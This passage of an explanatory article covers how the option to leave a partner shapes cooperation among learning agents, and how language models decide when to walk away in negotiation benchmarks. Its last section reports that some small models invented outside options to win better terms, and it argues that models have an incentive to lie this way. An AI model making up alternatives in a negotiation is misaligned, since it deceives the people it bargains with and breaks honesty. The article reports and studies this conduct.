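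Leaving gives a population another way to escape universal defection. If everyone defects, an agent that defects and then leaves earns no less than the others, so this behaviour can spread by chance. Once it has spread, a mutant can gain by defecting once, staying, and cooperating with any partner that also stays.

### Learning when to leave

Out-for-Tat is the rule of staying with a partner who cooperated and leaving one who defected. Earlier models assumed that everyone followed it. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, a 2016 study, includes one such model and an experiment with people. In the model, only pairs of cooperators stay together, and cooperators and defectors end up coexisting. The model does not explain why self-interested agents would adopt the rule.

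In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) let agents learn when to leave. They used a population of 20 Q-learners and episodes of 20 rounds. If both agents in a pair cooperated, each got 3, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing.

Before each round, every agent chose whether to keep its partner. If either member of a pair wanted to leave, both went into a pool, where the program paired agents at random. All agents then chose whether to cooperate. They based both decisions only on their current partner's last action.

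The population went through four phases:

| Episodes | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0–500 | To defect, while changing partners often |
| 500–3,000 | To stay with a partner, or at least with one who cooperated, though most still defected |
| 3,000–20,000 | To use Out-for-Tat or always stay, while more agents began to cooperate |
| 20,000–100,000 | To cooperate always or to play Tit-for-Tat, which copies the partner's last action |

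By episode 100,000, nearly 80% of agents were cooperating. In longer runs, the rate levelled off at about 85%. When the program instead paired agents at random in every round, defection quickly took over. Populations of 40 and 60 agents gave practically the same results as populations of 20.

Leung and Turrini think Out-for-Tat came before Tit-for-Tat because it is easier to learn. An agent benefits from staying with a cooperator, whether it then cooperates with that partner or exploits it, and it loses nothing by leaving a defector. Once many agents leave defectors, defecting brings lower rewards, and cooperating becomes worth learning.

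By the end, about a fifth of agents changed partners in each round. Most decisions to leave came from agents that always defected, which had little reason to stay because Tit-for-Tat players retaliated against them.

Leung and Turrini also ran a version in which every agent had to follow Out-for-Tat. Cooperation again exceeded 80%, about the same level as when agents were free to choose, but mutual defection declined faster.

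When the agents met a new partner, they could see what that partner had just done to another agent, information that strangers often lack. A defector that left its victim therefore could not hide the defection from its next partner.

### Meeting a partner with no known history

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, removed this advantage. They kept the same payoffs and 20 agents, but an agent now knew nothing about a new partner until the two had played once. Each agent could learn one way of behaving in the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

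Cooperation still became the most common behaviour, reaching 75% after five million episodes. Most agents learned to defect against a new partner in the first round but stay anyway. From the second round, they either always cooperated or played Tit-for-Tat, and many left partners who defected. The initial defection is the trust-building phase again, which Russell and colleagues call a hazing period. It discourages leaving, because the next partner will probably defect at first too.

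About a quarter of the agents changed partners in each round. New partners usually defected against each other, so first meetings probably account for much of the missing cooperation.

Some agents learned the reverse of Out-for-Tat for the first round. They left new partners who had cooperated and stayed with those who had defected. An agent that has exploited a cooperator can use this rule to avoid retaliation, and might find another cooperator to exploit. Nearly 70% of agents learned to defect in the first round and either follow this rule or always stay.

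The outcome was worse when Russell and colleagues let agents learn separate behaviour for the first round, the second round and all later rounds. Cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes, and most agents now defected in both of the first two rounds. Russell and colleagues suggest that agents found it harder to learn which behaviour was rewarding in the long run because more strategies were in use and partners changed often.

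More information about partners can also reduce cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), 32 agents used neural networks instead of tables, and each could choose its next opponent from the whole population. When agents did not know who their opponents were, the number of an opponent's past actions they saw (one, five or ten) made no significant difference.

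When agents saw the opponent's identity and only one past action, fewer than 30% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. Son and colleagues explain that defectors could pick out agents who always cooperated and avoid those who retaliated. With five or ten past actions visible, mutual cooperation rose above 50% even though agents still saw identities.

An agent that can only leave has less opportunity for this kind of exploitation, because it cannot choose whom it meets next. The right to leave may therefore affect cooperation differently from the right to choose a particular partner.

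### How much agents need to differ

Leaving a defector helps only if the next partner is likely to be better. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) turned this idea into a mathematical condition in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. In their game, an agent that cooperates gives up c and its partner gains b. Each agent cooperates with the same probability in every round of an episode, whatever its partner does, so it cannot learn Tit-for-Tat. The model imposes Out-for-Tat on all agents.

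Consider an episode of two rounds. Let y be the first partner's probability of cooperating and μ the average probability in the population.

1. If the agent defects in the first round, the pair splits up. The next partner cooperates with an average probability of μ.
2. If the agent cooperates, its partner also cooperates with probability y, and they stay together. Otherwise the agent gets a new partner. The chance of meeting cooperation in the second round is therefore y² + (1 − y)μ.
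3. Averaging this over all possible first partners gives E[y²] + μ − μ², where E[y²] is the average of y². This equals μ + Var(y), where Var(y) is the variance of y, a measure of how much agents differ in how often they cooperate.

Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the chance of meeting cooperation in the second by Var(y). That is worth b × Var(y) to the agent and costs it c. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and brings no later benefit, because the episode is over. The agent uses the same probability in both rounds, so on average learning makes it more cooperative only if

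b × Var(y) > 2c.

If all agents cooperated equally often, the variance would be zero. A partner who had just cooperated would then be no more likely than a stranger to cooperate next time, so agents would have no reason to cooperate in order to keep that partner.

The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, which it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. Russell and colleagues' condition can therefore hold only if b is more than 8c, although they give the limit as 4c.

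If b is 10 and c is 1, the variance has to exceed 0.2. The table shows what this means for four populations.

| How often agents cooperate | Variance | b × Var(y) − 2c |
|---|---|---|
| All of them half the time | 0 | −2.00 |
| Spread evenly from never to always | 0.083 | −1.17 |
| Half of them 10% of the time, half 90% | 0.160 | −0.40 |
| Half of them 5% of the time, half 95% | 0.2025 | +0.025 |

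In a two-round episode, cooperation grows only if the population is already sharply divided, even when cooperating gives the partner ten times what the cooperator gives up. Russell and colleagues also prove that, on average, this growth stops before everyone always cooperates.

Longer episodes relax the condition because an agent has more chances to benefit from keeping a good partner. In an episode of H rounds, cooperation costs c in every round, but it can improve the next round in all except the last. For an agent that almost never cooperates, Russell and colleagues' formulas give

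(H − 1) × b × Var(y) > H × c.

With b = 10 and c = 1, the variance such an agent needs falls from 0.2 for two rounds to 0.125 for five and about 0.105 for twenty. The population divided between 10% and 90% would meet the condition in a five-round episode. As episodes get longer, the minimum b for this agent falls towards 4c. An agent that cooperates more often can gain more because it may keep a good partner for several rounds.

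Russell and colleagues also prove that whenever the two-round condition holds, cooperation is beneficial in longer episodes too. The condition is stricter than necessary for those longer episodes.

The reverse of Out-for-Tat, in which a pair stays together only if both defect, leads to the same two-round condition. An agent that cooperates always gets a new partner, while one that defects risks staying with a partner who often defects. The defecting agent's chance of meeting cooperation in the next round is μ − Var(y), so cooperating is again better by Var(y). If pairs always stay together or always split up, an agent's action has no effect on its next partner, and the population moves towards complete defection.

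These results describe the average direction of learning. Individual agents' luck varies, so even agents that start out identical drift apart, which creates variance. Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with b = 3 and c = 0.1, for which the two-round condition requires a variance above 0.067. One of their starting populations had a variance of only 0.05, but under Out-for-Tat it still split into cooperators and defectors.

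In another simulation, all agents started by cooperating half the time. A group of cooperators formed when the learning rate was high, because each agent then reacted more strongly to its own luck. The variance condition therefore does not reliably predict whether cooperation can appear among agents that learn from noisy experience. It better explains why differences between agents matter once they are allowed to leave.

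### Language models at the bargaining table

The agents in these simulations learn by playing one game thousands or millions of times, but a language model usually has to decide when to walk away based on a description of the negotiation.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that includes negotiations in which no deal is possible. Thirteen language models each negotiated prices 1,800 times against a simulated buyer or seller. Each model had a private limit, such as the highest price it could pay without losing money. The simulated side also had a limit, which it never crossed.

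So when the two limits leave no room for a deal, any agreement is a mistake by the model. But in a negotiation between two language models, either one could have gone past its limit.

Zhang and colleagues report these false agreements separately from the deals that models reach when agreement is possible. A simple deal rate would hide the difference. If one negotiation in five has no possible deal, a model that always agrees scores 100%, while one that correctly leaves those negotiations and agrees in the rest scores only 80%.

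The leading models reached nearly all the possible deals. They differed more in how much of the surplus they won and how well they inferred the other side's position. They also differed in how well they followed the rules, including their own limits. Some of these failures can be traced to their cause by giving the model more information. In one version of the test, the model receives the beliefs it should have formed from the other side's behaviour, and in another it learns the other side's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. If it still does badly with this information, the problem is how it acts on what it knows.

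In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues use a stricter test, counting a deal as possible only if it leaves both sides better off than their alternatives would. They reason that a party that would get the same either way may prefer to leave, because an agreement can bring risk, effort or damage to its reputation.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026) compares language models with a theoretically rational bargainer in negotiations over supply contracts. Each side has private information, and delay reduces the value of a deal.

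| | Language models | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of the possible surplus after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Most of the models' loss came from taking too long to agree. The study also found that more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. The high agreement rate is weak evidence of this ability because, although the rational bargainer reached agreement every time, a model that accepted almost anything could also have had a high rate.

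Results from different tests are hard to compare because they can depend on the model and the software around it, as an attempt to reproduce an earlier negotiation benchmark showed. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026) discusses that attempt and, to reduce the problem, runs the same procedure with two language models.

Language models may also invent outside options. *LLM Rationalis?* (December 2025) examined four small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Some made up alternatives to strengthen their position, and o4-mini did so most. The models were otherwise unsophisticated bargainers that tended to favour either the buyer or the seller whatever the situation and rarely asked questions to find out what the other side needed.

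These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the study is weak evidence about how often current models lie in this way. But models still have an incentive to lie, because claiming a false alternative can improve a model's share whenever the other side believes it, as when Omar gained 1 by pretending that he could get 2 elsewhere. If the lie doesn't win a better offer, the model can still accept an ordinary deal, so it risks little unless the other side believes the lie and lets it leave.
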